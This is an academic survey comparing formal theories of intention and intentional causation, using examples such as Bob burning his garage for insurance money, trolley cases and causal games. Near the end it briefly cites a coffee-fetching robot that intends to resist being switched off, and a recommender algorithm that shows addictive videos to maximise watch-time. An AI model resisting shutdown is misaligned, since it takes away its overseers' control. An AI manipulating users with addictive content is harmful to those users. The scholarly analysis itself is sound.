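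A logic is *hyperintensional* if it can distinguish sentences that are true in exactly the same worlds. Khaitovich and Özgün build one by borrowing from theories about the topics of sentences. They treat a decision problem as an item with no internal structure instead of as a partition. A function s assigns to each sentence the set of problems that making it true would at least partly solve. Problems can combine into larger ones, and whatever partly solves a problem also partly solves any larger problem that contains it. The agent intends φ if φ is true throughout Con and the problem she is working on belongs to s(φ).

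The two theories give different results if we delete w₂ from the garage model. The garage and the car then both burn in w₁ and both survive in w₃. Bob's decision problem has the cells {w₁} and {w₃}, so both outcomes are defined on it. Beddor and Goldstein's definition now implies that he intends to burn the car.

For Khaitovich and Özgün's version, let x be the problem of how to get the insurance money, y the problem of what to do about Alice's car, and z the two combined. With g for "the garage burns" and c for "the car burns", we can set

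- s(g) = {x, z}
- s(c) = {y, z}

Bob is working on x, which belongs to s(g) but not to s(c). He therefore intends to burn the garage but does not intend to burn the car, although the two sentences are true in the same world.

| Theory | Worlds | Burning the garage | Burning the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beddor and Goldstein | w₁, w₂, w₃ | intended | not intended |
| Beddor and Goldstein | w₁, w₃ | intended | intended |
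| Khaitovich and Özgün | w₁, w₃ | intended | not intended |

The objection to partitions depends on whether the model may include worlds that the agent has ruled out. Khaitovich and Özgün exclude them, because they represent what she knows as what is true in every world of the model. Beddor and Goldstein can include them, such as a world in which the citizen pays her taxes and the monarch spends them on roads. She knows this won't happen, but including it makes "her taxes are paid" and "her taxes go on ceremonies" different sets of worlds. This doesn't work for the teeth, because there is no possible world in which the chance of saving them is 50% and the chance of losing them is not. The teeth are therefore the better counterexample, though the example relies on a slightly unnatural description of what the man intends, since he might say that he just intends to give his teeth the best chance.

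Beddor and Goldstein had already revised their definition to fix a different problem. Suppose Ana's decision problem has only two cells, "ski at both Zermatt and Chamonix" and "don't ski at both". Skiing at Chamonix isn't defined on that partition, so under the original definition she could intend to ski at both resorts without intending to ski at Chamonix. In the revised version, a sentence is defined only if the partition is fine enough to settle each simple sentence in it. Ana then intends to ski at both resorts if and only if she intends to ski at each.

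This version can distinguish some logically equivalent sentences, because one may mention a topic that the other doesn't, but not two simple sentences that are true in the same worlds. Khaitovich and Özgün object with the example of a ticket clerk. A customer asks for a ticket for train (2;13), which the clerk knows leaves from platform 2 at 13:00. The clerk intends to sell a ticket for that train, but does not intend to sell one for a 13:00 departure, because the time is irrelevant to his task. This seems right, since he would still have done what he intended if the train had left at 13:30. But Beddor and Goldstein could again agree with this verdict if they included a world with a different timetable.

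Below, "sometimes" means that the principle can fail, but holds for simple sentences that no world in the model separates.

| Theory | Logical entailment | Known entailment | Logical equivalence | Known equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary operator | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Cohen and Levesque | no | no | yes | sometimes |
| Bare list | no | no | yes | sometimes |
| Beddor and Goldstein, first version | no | no | yes | sometimes |
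| Beddor and Goldstein, revised | no | no | no | sometimes |
| Khaitovich and Özgün | no | no | no | no |

Khaitovich and Özgün keep a restricted form of closure. If someone intends φ and knows that φ implies ψ, she intends ψ as long as ψ partly solves the problem she is working on. This rule gives the right result for the car only because we left x out of s(c), and we did that because we had already judged that burning the car would not help Bob get the money. Their logic also has no counterpart to the Causal Constraint. If we left x out of s(g) as well, Bob could intend to be paid, know that he won't be paid unless the garage burns, and not intend to burn it.

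### Does control explain the difference?

Khaitovich and Özgün explain their examples with a *control constraint*, under which people can intend only what they believe they control. The citizen controls whether she pays her taxes, but not what the monarch does with the money. Beddor and Goldstein use a similar constraint to explain why the police do not intend there to have been a murder.

The constraint does not explain why Bob doesn't intend to burn Alice's car. He knows he could have spared it by keeping the match in his pocket. In the ordinary sense, he controls what happens to the car as much as what happens to the garage. The dental patient could likewise avoid the pain by staying at home, and even the citizen could keep her money out of the ceremonies by not paying and accepting the penalty.

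Once Bob has dropped the match, he can save neither the car nor the garage, yet he does intend to burn the garage. So his inability to save the car at that point doesn't show that he doesn't intend to burn it. Khaitovich and Özgün mention a stricter notion of control, which also requires the explanation of the outcome to centre on what the agent does. This may exclude the ceremonies, which we would explain by the monarch's habits, but it doesn't exclude the loss of the car, which happened because Bob started a fire next to it.

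Beddor and Goldstein seem to accept that control is not enough for intention. When they discuss how to treat reports of intentions about things beyond someone's control, they distinguish the outcomes an agent believes she can control from the acts in her decision problem. They count the hangover as one of those outcomes but not as one of those acts. Control may therefore be necessary for intending something, but it can't distinguish means from avoidable side-effects.

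### Intending one thing rather than another

Peet (2022), in *Contrastive Intentions*, thinks that intention relates an agent to an alternative as well as to an act or outcome. In his example, a billionaire offers Ben $3 million to fill a house with poisonous gas. After Ben starts pumping, he discovers a family inside. He does not want to kill them, but he carries on for the money. It seems false that Ben intends to kill the family, yet it is natural to say that he intends to kill them *rather than stop pumping*. He does not intend to kill them rather than let them live, since he would do nothing to stop them leaving.

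Peet suggests that "Ben intends to kill the family", when no alternative is mentioned, normally means that Ben intends to kill them rather than not kill them. Peet calls this an all-out intention, and Ben does not have it. By the same reasoning, the dental patient intends to be in pain rather than leave the tooth unfilled, but has no all-out intention to be in pain.

Peet's main argument is about deliberation. It seems that someone who seriously considers a consequence of an act and decides to go ahead has decided on the consequence too, and that rational people intend what they decide to do. Together, these principles imply that Ben intends to kill the family. Peet keeps both in a qualified form, in which Ben decides and intends only to kill them rather than stop pumping. The reflective drinker can therefore take the hangover into account when she decides, and Peet doesn't have to filter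 it out afterwards.

The view also applies to Bratman's player, who aims at two targets and knows that he cannot hit both. Peet says the player intends to hit the first rather than neither, and the second rather than neither. These intentions are consistent and do not combine into an intention to hit both. Unlike Ramírez Abarca, Peet can then say that the player hit the first target intentionally.

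It is less clear why Ben's attitude to the deaths should count as an intention, since he does not look for ways to bring them about. Peet replies that this attitude still gives Ben the practical problem of overcoming his scruples, perhaps by looking away or thinking about the money. But a man who cared nothing for the family would have no scruples to overcome. Peet accepts that such a man would not intend their deaths even in the contrastive sense, which means that the more callous killer has less of an intention to kill.

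This view can also make means look like side-effects. Peet compares an all-out intention to a ranking that puts an outcome above every alternative. Bob does not rank burning the car that high, because he would rather burn the garage and spare the car. But he does not rank burning the garage that high either, because he would rather keep it and have the insurer pay him by mistake. Peet allows us to limit the ranking to realistic alternatives, which would rule out the insurer's mistake. But it would also rule out burning the garage and sparing the car, because Bob is certain that any fire will destroy the car.

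Peet could answer that these alternatives affect Bob's plan differently. If Alice moved her car, Bob could carry on as before, but if the insurer paid by mistake, he would give up his intention to burn the garage. This distinction seems right, but it assumes that burning the garage is part of the plan and burning the car is not. The assumption holds because the money depends on the garage burning but not on the car burning, and the equations of a causal model can express this difference.

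## How does a causal model pick out the outcomes an agent acts for?

The insurer pays Bob because the garage burns, and the loss of Alice's car doesn't affect the payment. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner base a test on this kind of difference. Suppose an outcome of Bob's act were going to happen whatever he did. If another act would then be at least as good for him, he acted to affect that outcome. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, Bob would do better not to start the fire, so he acts to get the money. If Alice's car were going to burn anyway, he would still want the fire, so he doesn't act to burn the car.

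### Intending an act

To apply the test, we have to know what Bob would prefer in situations that he doesn't expect to arise. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore describe an agent by an *epistemic state*, which consists of

- the combinations of causal model and setting that the agent considers possible,
- a probability for each combination, and
- a utility for every world, where a world gives a value to every variable inside the model.

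Because the first item includes models as well as settings, the agent can be unsure about what causes what.

They define intending an act separately from intending an outcome. An agent intended an act if he performed it, could have performed at least one other act, and had no act available with a higher expected utility. Bob could have kept the match, but keeping it is worth 0 to him and dropping it is worth 65, so he intended to drop it.

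Someone who lights a cigarette while thinking that he would do better not to fails the last condition, because he has a better act available. By this definition, he did not intend to light it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner exclude such cases by assuming that agents maximise expected utility. They acknowledge that real agents don't have complete probabilities and utilities, and that maximising expected utility may not be the right rule.

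### Fixing an outcome

For outcomes, the definition compares the agent's act with a *reference set* of alternatives. To test a set of variables X, we calculate each alternative's expected utility as if the variables in X had, in every setting, the values that the agent's actual act would give them there. X passes if at least one alternative then has at least as high an expected utility as the actual act. The agent *intends to affect* a variable if the variable belongs to a set that passes and has no smaller subset that passes.

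Bob's only alternative is to keep the match, so that is the whole reference set. Dropping the match is worth 65.

| Variable fixed at its value under the fire | Utility of keeping the match | Passes? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | no |
| G (the garage burns) | 65 | yes |
| I (the insurer pays) | 100 | yes |
| C (Alice's car burns) | −5 | no |

Bob therefore intends to affect G and I, the end and the means, but not C, the side-effect. C fails the test by itself, and any larger set that contains C and passes also contains G or I, which pass without C.

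G passes even though Bob would rather keep his garage. If it were going to burn anyway, he would get the money and would not need the match. Khaitovich and Özgün got the right result for the car only by stipulating that burning it would not help solve Bob's problem. Here the result follows from his utilities and the equations that specify what depends on what.

However, G passes only because of a tie, and a small change can break the tie. Suppose Bob enjoys dropping lit matches, which adds 1 to his utility when he drops one. Dropping the match is now worth 66, but keeping it while the garage burns is still worth 65. G fails, so Bob no longer counts as intending to burn the garage. We can restore the expected result by adding a variable for his enjoyment, because G and the enjoyment then pass together and neither passes alone.

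The test does not require Bob to know that his plan will work. If he gives the insurer a 50% chance of accepting the claim, dropping the match has an expected utility of 15. If he kept the match but the insurer still paid in exactly the settings where it would have paid after a fire, his expected utility would be 50, so I passes the test. The assassin who takes a long shot can likewise intend to hit his victim, as long as he thinks the shot is worth taking.

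In *other reason*, we use the equations that Bob believes, which contain no link from the garage to the insurer. If the cleared ground is worth 50 to him, he expects 15 from the fire. He thinks the insurer will pay nothing in either case, so fixing I at 0 makes no difference, and keeping the match is still worth 0. I therefore fails the test, and Bob does not intend to get the money.

### Two victims and a dead patient

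In another example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis, and going to jail is worth -200. If he puts the risk of jail at 10%, planting the bomb is worth 80. Leaving the bomb at home is worth 100 if Rufus's death is held fixed, but 0 if only Sibella's is. Louis therefore intends to affect whether Rufus dies, but not whether Sibella does.

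Suppose that each death is worth 50 to him. If only one death were fixed, leaving the bomb at home would be worth only 50, so neither variable passes alone, although Louis plainly intends both deaths. If both were fixed, leaving the bomb at home would be worth 100, so the pair passes. This is why the definition looks at sets of variables. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) describes a similar case, in which a man blows up his own plane, which is insured under two policies.

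Without the clause about smaller subsets, we could add any side-effect to a set that passes. Ashton restates the clause so that we check only the smaller subsets that still contain the variable in question. Under that version, I and C pass together at 95 and C fails alone, so Bob would intend to burn Alice's car. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid this result because they also check I alone, and it passes.

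The number of sets to check doubles with each added variable, so the test is hard to run on a large model. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner point out that the test remains manageable if we can assume the agent acts for only a few outcomes.

So far, the definition picks out variables rather than values. This isn't enough for a doctor who removes part of a patient's lung as the only hope of curing his cancer, when the patient then dies. The doctor intended to affect whether the patient lived, but he did not intend him to die. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore say that an agent *intends to bring about* a value of a variable if

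1. he intends to affect the variable,
2. he thinks that his act might give it that value, and
3. no other value that he thinks his act might give it has a higher expected utility.

The doctor thus intends to cure the patient, even though he fails. Under the third condition, to which Ward and colleagues object, only the best possible value counts. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that "intends" can sound odd when an act is risky. Someone who buys a lottery ticket *hopes* to win $5 million, and a doctor whose operation has a 30% chance of success *hopes* to cure the patient. They add that people with such hopes may also be content with less, such as a smaller prize or ten years of remission.

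### Acting for more than one thing

No formula in stit logic could show whether Bob burned the garage for the money or for a vegetable plot. The fixed-outcome test can sometimes distinguish these motives, depending on how much he values each outcome. If the plot is worth v to Bob, burning the garage is worth 65 + v. With the payment fixed, keeping the match is worth 100.

- If v is 35 or less, the payment passes alone, and Bob does not intend to clear the plot.
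- If v is more than 35, the payment fails alone. The payment and the plot pass together, so he intends both.

Since the money would have been reason enough for the fire, Bob counts as acting for the plot only if the plot would also have been reason enough.

This is a sensible way to separate a motive from a bonus, but it does not meet Davidson's challenge about people who act on only one of their reasons. Suppose the plot is worth 40 to Bob, but he burns the garage only for the money. His beliefs and utilities are the same as if he had acted for both, so the definition implies that he intended both. The utilities represent how much he wants each thing, but not which of his wants moved him to act.

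The definition can also exclude an end because the agent values the means for its own sake. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student for whom studying has a utility of -1, good grades 10, and the job they lead to another 10, so choosing to study is worth 19 in total. If the job is fixed, not studying is worth only 10, so the job fails the test. If the grades are fixed, not studying is worth 20, because the grades still lead to the job. The grades therefore pass the test on their own, and by this definition the student does not intend to get the job.

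To correct this, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add a variable for the sense of accomplishment she gets from good grades, and attach the first 10 to that instead of to the grades. The accomplishment and the job then pass the test only together, so she intends both, and she still intends to get good grades. This gives the right answer, but it is hard to believe that her intention to get a job depends on whether a modeller separates her grades from her pleasure in them.

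Ashton also worries that the test requires utilities for situations that make no sense, such as an insurance payout for a plane that has not exploded. Bob's case is less strange, since an insurer can pay by mistake, but the value we give to a mistaken payment can change the result. If Bob would have to return it, the payment is worth nothing to him while the garage is standing. I then fails the test and G still passes, so by this test Bob intends to burn his garage but not to get paid. We can again fix this by adding a variable, this time for money that he gets to keep. In each of these cases, however, we need to know what the agent is trying to achieve before we can tell that a variable is missing.

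### Which alternatives belong in the reference set?

Most agents, unlike Bob, have more than one alternative. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a philanthropist, Daniel, who can fund one of two programmes or do nothing. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and running either programme costs him 1.

| Choice | Schools | Clinics | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme 1 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Programme 2 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
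| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Daniel chooses programme 1 and seems to intend to support both schools and clinics. Suppose the reference set contains programme 2 and doing nothing. With five schools fixed, programme 2 would be worth 9, as much as programme 1, so the schools pass the test alone. With four clinics fixed, programme 2 would be worth only 5 and doing nothing 4, so the clinics fail, and Daniel intends to support only schools. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, that alternative would be worth 5 with the schools fixed, 4 with the clinics fixed and 9 with both fixed, so he intends to support both.

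Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner often compare an act only with doing nothing or with what everyone expected the agent to do, but they allow other alternatives. In one example, an agent can save George, save Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes, or save nobody. He saves George. If this act is compared only with saving nobody, he doesn't count as intending to protect his shoes, because they would have been safe either way. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think he does intend to protect them, and they get this result by also comparing his act with saving Tom and Jim, the choice society regards as moral.

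They recognise that this flexibility might look ad hoc, but reply that there are principled reasons for including an act, such as its being the least costly or the socially best. These reasons don't always settle which acts to include. Adding an alternative makes it easier for any set of variables to pass, and once a small set passes, it can rule out a larger one. A bigger reference set can therefore add an intention, as with the shoes, or remove one, as with the clinics.

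*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) proposed an earlier version of the test that compares the agent's plan with every other plan. One of the paper's cases shows why comparing a plan only with doing nothing is sometimes too narrow. A runaway trolley is heading for one person. The agent throws a switch that sends it towards five people, planning to throw a second switch that will send it down an empty track. Under the test, he acts to save the five if his plan is compared with throwing only the first switch, but not if it is compared with doing nothing, because the five would have survived then too.

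A free choice of reference set could be abused in court. Suppose Bob lit the fire at the back of the garage because lighting it at the front was more trouble. Either fire would have brought him the insurance money. If we compare what he did only with lighting the fire at the front, he does not count as intending to get paid, and a defence lawyer could argue that he had no intent to defraud.

It seems better to compare the act with one alternative at a time and to name it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's own example supports this. A man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend instead of one that would have paid the same and pleased his parents. By taking the first job rather than no job, he intends to earn the money and impress his girlfriend, but by taking it rather than the second job, he intends only to impress her. Both statements seem true, and they resemble Peet's claims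 about intending one thing rather than another. Similarly, Daniel intends to support schools and clinics rather than do nothing, but he chooses programme 1 over programme 2 for the sake of the schools.

If we read the results this way, the choice of reference set isn't arbitrary, because different sets correspond to different questions. We still have to decide which question matters when someone simply asks whether Bob intended to get the money. For a crime, the natural comparison is with not committing it, and by that comparison Bob did intend to get the money.

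### Did the climber have an alternative?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner argue that Davidson's climber did not intend to let go of the rope, because intending an act requires that another act was possible, and he had no other options at that moment. They give the same explanation of why an epileptic does not intend to have a seizure. If the climber had stayed calm, he might have let go at the same moment with other options open to him, and then he would have intended to let go.

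The result for the climber depends entirely on this condition, because letting go was the best thing for him given his own preferences. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat Chisholm's nephew differently. The nephew would have preferred not to hit the pedestrian, because he thought the man was very unlikely to be his uncle, so hitting him did not maximise expected utility. But if the nephew had recognised his uncle just as he lost control of the car, hitting him would have been the best outcome for the nephew, and only the lack of alternatives could explain why he did not intend it.

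A lack of alternatives is probably not what makes these movements unintentional. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a story by Frankfurt in which Jones poisons Smith's drink. If Jones had not done so, a man called Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith. In this version, Jones could have left out the poison. The story could be changed so that Black would have forced him to use it. Poisoning Smith is then the only thing Jones can do, so by the definition he does not intend to do it. Yet Black never intervenes, and Jones acts just as he would if Black did not exist.

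Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner could reply that Jones was choosing between what he took to be options, while the climber was not choosing at all. This seems right, but it means the test should be whether the agent's choice controlled the movement, not how many movements were possible. We could represent this with separate variables for what Bob decides and what his hand does. In *nerves* his hand opens no matter what he decides, while in the original story it opens only if he decides to drop the match.

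With only one variable for both, we have to decide whether the slip was an act before we can apply the definition, as we did in stit logic. A similar problem arises for someone who acts with a gun to his head. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that whether he intended the act depends on whether we count sacrificing his life as an option. But someone who hands over his wallet at gunpoint does so intentionally, even if he had no reasonable alternative, so we shouldn't put him in the same category as the climber.

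### The trolley and the loop

In the standard trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and an agent can pull a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one man. In a variant by Judith Jarvis Thomson, the side track loops back to the main track ahead of the five, so the trolley would kill them if the man's body did not stop it. People usually judge that pulling the lever is less permissible in the loop case, although the number of deaths is the same.

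Suppose each death costs the agent 1. Pulling the lever is then worth −1 in both cases, and not pulling it is worth −5.

| Case | Outcome fixed | Utility of not pulling | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side track | The five survive | 0 | yes |
| Side track | The man dies | −6 | no |
| Loop | The trolley stops before the five | 0 | yes |
| Loop | The trolley hits the man | −1 | yes |
| Loop | The man dies | −6 | no |

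When the man is on the side track, his death is a side-effect. When he is on the loop, the agent intends the trolley to hit him, because the collision stops the trolley, but does not intend him to die. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues reach the same result and suggest that the intention to hit him could explain why people judge the two cases differently.

The result for the loop changes if we use a single variable for the collision and the death. Fixing that variable stops the trolley, so the variable passes the test, and the agent intends the man to die. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think this model is appropriate for someone who cannot imagine the trolley hitting the man without killing him. But it is strange that someone's intention should be worse because they cannot imagine the man surviving.

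The finer model also has a problem, because deaths very close to what an agent wants can count as unintended. Suppose a robber shoots a guard in the head to get past him. The robber only needs the guard to be incapacitated, so if the death has its own variable, the robber does not intend it. To cover such deaths, Ashton adds a separate definition of oblique intent.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also tested their model on 100 people recruited online. Participants read about Hank, who sent a trolley from one track to another. The story had 11 versions, which placed one, two or five strangers or Hank's brother on each track. Participants said whether Hank had thrown the switch "in order to" kill the people on the side track, and whether he had thrown it in order not to kill those on the main track.

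In every arrangement, participants were more likely to say that Hank acted to save people than to kill them. They were most likely to say that he acted to kill when he saved no more people than he killed, or when he sent the trolley towards his brother. The model fitted the answers closely (R = 0.97). However, all 11 arrangements used the ordinary side track, where killing the people on it does nothing to save the others. The experiment therefore supports the model's account of how observers infer what Hank wants, but it does not test whether they separate means from side-effects as the model does. For the loop, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues relied on earlier findings about what people consider permissible.

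### Games with several agents

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) extends the test to *causal games*, causal models in which several agents have their own decisions and utilities. Each agent has a policy, a rule for what to do given what it observes. To find out what one agent intends, we hold the other agents' policies fixed and apply the test to that agent's expected utility.

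In their example, one robot moves quickly through a warehouse, which risks breaking things. When a second robot sees this, it patrols, and its patrolling gets in the first robot's way. Under the test, the second robot does not intend to obstruct the first. It intends to affect only its own utility, which is a trivial result because an agent whose utility is fixed has no reason to prefer one act to another. To find out what the robot is patrolling for, we would need another variable for whatever the patrol achieves. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid the trivial result by treating utility as a measure of how good a world is, not as a variable within it.

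The two approaches also differ in whose beliefs the model represents. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use the beliefs of the agent whose intentions are in question. Hammond and colleagues assume all the agents know the structure of the game, which they suggest may suit an outsider judging the agents, such as an arbiter or a system designer. Under that assumption, we cannot represent Bob's ignorance in *other reason*. They note that relaxing the assumption should allow more subjective definitions.

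They also propose versions of the test in which the other agents can adapt their policies. This matters when someone adopts a policy because of how others will respond to it. For example, an insurer might decide to investigate every claim so that people like Bob will expect an investigation and leave their garages alone. If we hold Bob's policy fixed, the insurer's decision makes no difference to what he does, so under the test the insurer cannot be acting to deter him.

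## What does a causal model say when the intended outcome comes about by luck?

Suppose Bob thinks there is a 10% chance that lightning will burn down the garage tonight whatever he does. If it does, Alice's car will burn too and the insurer will pay. He drops the match anyway. The fixed-outcome test correctly implies that he intends to get paid. But it attaches his intention to the payment however it comes about, so it gives the same result whether or not lightning strikes. If lightning strikes first, Bob gets the money he intended, but he would have got it without dropping the match.

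Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call intending to bring something about prospective, meaning it depends on what the agent believed and wanted before acting. Their test for it therefore doesn't need to treat a night with lightning differently, but a test of what Bob *did* intentionally does. Ward and colleagues revised the test so that it applies to particular outcomes in particular circumstances.

### Several reasons, several settings

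They start with the fixed-outcome test, applied to a particular outcome instead of a variable. In one example, a robotic surgeon operates on a patient who would certainly die without surgery. Withholding the surgery would be just as good as operating if his survival were guaranteed, but no better than before if his death were guaranteed, so the robot can intend only his survival.

People can act for several reasons at once, so Ward and colleagues test minimal sets of outcomes, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner did for the two bomb victims. Alice gives to charity to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction, though she would not give for any one of these reasons alone. If each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs her 6, giving is worth 6 overall. Keeping her money would be worth 4 if one benefit were guaranteed and 8 if two were, so guaranteeing any two would make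 keeping it the better choice. Each benefit belongs to such a pair, so she intends all three. Donating also signs her up for a newsletter, but she does not intend to receive it, because guaranteeing it would not make keeping the money more attractive.

The revision also has to account for chance. A spy sends enemy submarines signals meant to lead them into a minefield, which may lie to the east or the west. When it lies to the east, he intentionally causes them to go east, and likewise for the west. He knows where the minefield is, so we could apply the old test separately for each direction. But he does not know whether his signal will get through. If it is lost and the submarines pick the fatal direction at random, they go where he wanted, but he did not intentionally cause them to. The definition must therefore distinguish settings that the agent cannot tell apart.

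### Fixing an outcome in some settings only

Ward and colleagues do this with a *contextual intervention*, which sets a variable to a chosen value in some settings and leaves its equation unchanged in the rest. For example, we can fix Bob's payment on the nights without lightning and let it depend on the garage on the others.

An agent intentionally causes an outcome in a given setting if we can find a set of variables that includes the outcome's variable, and choose settings for each of them, so that

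1. the given setting is among those chosen for the outcome's variable,
2. some alternative in the reference set is at least as good as what the agent did, once we fix each variable, in its chosen settings, at the value that the agent's actual policy gives it, and
3. no smaller set of variables would pass, and no variable could do with fewer settings.

To apply this to the garage, we add a background variable L, which is 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if not. We change the garage's equation so that it burns if either D or L is 1, and leave the other equations as they were. Dropping the match has a utility of 65 in both settings. The table gives the utility of keeping it.

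| Where we fix the payment | No lightning (0.9) | Lightning (0.1) | Expected utility | At least 65? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 65 | 6.5 | no |
| Lightning only | 0 | 65 | 6.5 | no |
| No lightning only | 100 | 65 | 96.5 | yes |
| Both | 100 | 65 | 96.5 | yes |

Fixing the payment in both settings passes, but so does fixing it only in the setting without lightning, and the third condition requires the smaller set. Bob therefore intentionally causes the payment when there is no lightning, but not when there is. The result is the same for the burning of the garage, but only by a tie, because keeping the match is worth exactly 65 if the garage burns anyway. Fixing the loss of Alice's car in the setting without lightning makes keeping the match worth 2, so Bob does not intentionally cause the loss in either setting.

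The definition thus gives the right result for *lightning*. Unlike Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, it also requires success. Suppose the insurer may refuse the claim. In the settings where it refuses, there is no payment, so Bob can't have intentionally caused one. We can still conclude that he burned the garage *in order to* get paid, but only if he intentionally causes the payment in at least one of the other settings he considered possible.

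### Was the decision a cause?

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, the agent's decision is an actual cause of it in the agent's own model. They use a definition of actual cause that Halpern developed with Judea Pearl. One event is an actual cause of another if both happened, the second would not have happened without the first, and the first contains nothing superfluous. The last condition rules out "dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing" as a cause of a fire.

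We may hold other facts fixed when we ask what would have happened without an event. Suppose Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock, and Billy would have thrown his own rock if she hadn't. Without Suzy's throw, the bottle would still have broken. But if we hold fixed that Billy did not throw, the bottle would not have broken without Suzy's throw, so her throw is an actual cause.

The main step of the proof uses the requirement that no setting be superfluous. If the payment has to be fixed in a certain setting, then fixing it there must change the value of the alternative, which can happen only if the alternative would otherwise have led to a different outcome in that setting. So the agent's decision made the difference there. When we fix several outcomes together, the difference may show up only while the others are held at their actual values, but the definition of an actual cause allows for that.

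The converse does not hold. Suppose that Bob's match burns the garage exactly as he planned, and that lightning would have burned it a minute later. His match is an actual cause of the fire, for the same reason as Suzy's throw. But the insurer would have paid in that setting whatever he did, so fixing the payment there changes nothing, and by the definition he does not intentionally cause the payment. That seems wrong, because his plan worked and a bolt that never reached the garage should not matter. The deliberative stit gives the same result. So the condition that excludes the lucky outcome in *lightning* also excludes some outcomes that aren't lucky.

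Ward and colleagues' definition does not quite support their inference that nobody intentionally causes an outcome that would have been the same under every policy. Suppose Suzy knows that Billy will throw if she doesn't. She gains 10 if the bottle breaks, loses 5 if Billy throws, and loses 1 if she throws. Throwing is then worth 9 to her, and not throwing is worth 5.

| What we guarantee if Suzy does not throw | Bottle | Billy | Utility |
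|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | breaks | throws | 5 |
| The bottle breaks | breaks | throws | 5 |
| Billy does not throw | survives | does not throw | 0 |
| Both | breaks | does not throw | 10 |

Only the pair passes, so Suzy intentionally causes the bottle to break, although it would have broken whatever she did. The proof of the inference mistakenly overlooks the possibility of holding other facts fixed, but the theorem itself is unaffected. The verdict about Suzy is also right, but it depends on her minding Billy throwing, and it is hard to see why that should decide whether she broke the bottle intentionally.

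A second theorem concerns the model's graph, in which an arrow runs from each variable to those that depend on it directly. An agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome lies on a path of arrows from the agent's decision to the agent's utility. Otherwise, fixing the outcome would be superfluous, either because no path leads to it from the decision, so the alternative would leave it unchanged, or because no path leads from it to the utility, so it cannot affect the utility.

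Ward and colleagues also prove that for any graph with such a path, some choice of equations makes the agent intentionally cause the outcome. The graph alone therefore shows only which outcomes the agent could be acting for. In our model, a path runs from Bob's decision through Alice's car to his utility because he slightly regrets her loss. If he hated her, the graph would be the same, but he would have burned the garage partly to destroy her car.

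The same condition on paths identifies an *instrumental control incentive*, a formal counterpart of an instrumental goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues as a means to another. In an example from Ward and colleagues, a robot tasked with fetching coffee intends to get the beans, operate the espresso machine, and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before the coffee arrives.

### The viewer who falls asleep

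Ward and colleagues also argue that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition has two serious faults. In their example, an algorithm recommends videos and tries to maximise watch-time. A viewer is equally likely to want comedy or drama, and watches a video only if it is the kind he wants or is addictive. The algorithm always shows him addictive videos. He also sometimes falls asleep with the app on, which gives the algorithm an even better result, but the algorithm cannot influence whether this happens.

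To see the faults, we need to treat watching awake and sleeping with the app on as separate outcomes. Suppose they are worth 1 and 2 to the algorithm, and switching off is worth 0. The algorithm intends to affect which of these happens. But under the 2018 definition, an agent intends to bring about only the best outcome it thinks its act might produce. So the algorithm intends the viewer to be asleep with the app on, which it cannot influence, and does not intend him to watch awake, even though that is why it shows him addictive videos.

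Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had already acknowledged that an agent may be content with less than the best value. They could also give the viewer's sleep its own variable. Fixing that variable would not change any choice, so the algorithm would not intend the sleep, and watching awake would be the best value of the remaining variable. But the modeller would have to know which outcomes the algorithm can influence before choosing the variables. Ward and colleagues' definition gives the right result without this knowledge, because the viewer would sleep under any policy, so the settings in which he sleeps are superfluous.

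But the result for the awake viewer depends on the reference set. The algorithm could have earned just as much by showing each viewer what he wanted. If the reference set includes that policy, an alternative is as good without fixing any outcomes, so the algorithm intentionally causes nothing. To get the result, we have to compare the addictive videos with a policy that earns less, such as showing everyone comedy.

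The requirement to use as few settings as possible also has an unwelcome effect. We can see this by adding a 20% chance of rain, which affects nothing, to the model without lightning. If we fix the payment only on dry nights, keeping the match is worth 80, which is already more than 65. The wet nights are then unnecessary, so if it rains, Bob does not intentionally cause the payment. He does still intentionally burn the garage, because fixing the garage on dry nights alone makes keeping the match worth only 52. It is absurd that rain should make the payment unintentional while the burning remains intentional, since the rain affects neither.

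The problem arises because Bob would have started the fire even for a smaller chance of payment. Including every setting in which fixing the payment makes keeping the match more attractive would be better. This brings the wet nights back in and still leaves out the nights with lightning. It does not help with the case where lightning would have struck a minute later, since the payment would have come anyway.

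### When the agent's model is false

So far, Bob's model has been accurate and has included the chance of lightning. If he never thought of lightning, his model has only one setting, in which the match burns the garage and the insurer pays. The definition then implies that he intentionally causes the payment, even if lightning in fact burned the garage before the match could. But whether he got the money by luck shouldn't depend on whether he had considered lightning.

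Under the definition, an agent can even intentionally cause an outcome that never occurs. If Bob's match goes out and nothing burns, he still intentionally causes the fire in his own model. Ward and colleagues consider this an advantage, since whether someone intended a result should not depend on whether they succeeded. That is reasonable if the question is what Bob was trying to do. But then "intentionally causes" is a misleading name, and the theorem about actual causes guarantees only that Bob's decision caused the outcome in his model.

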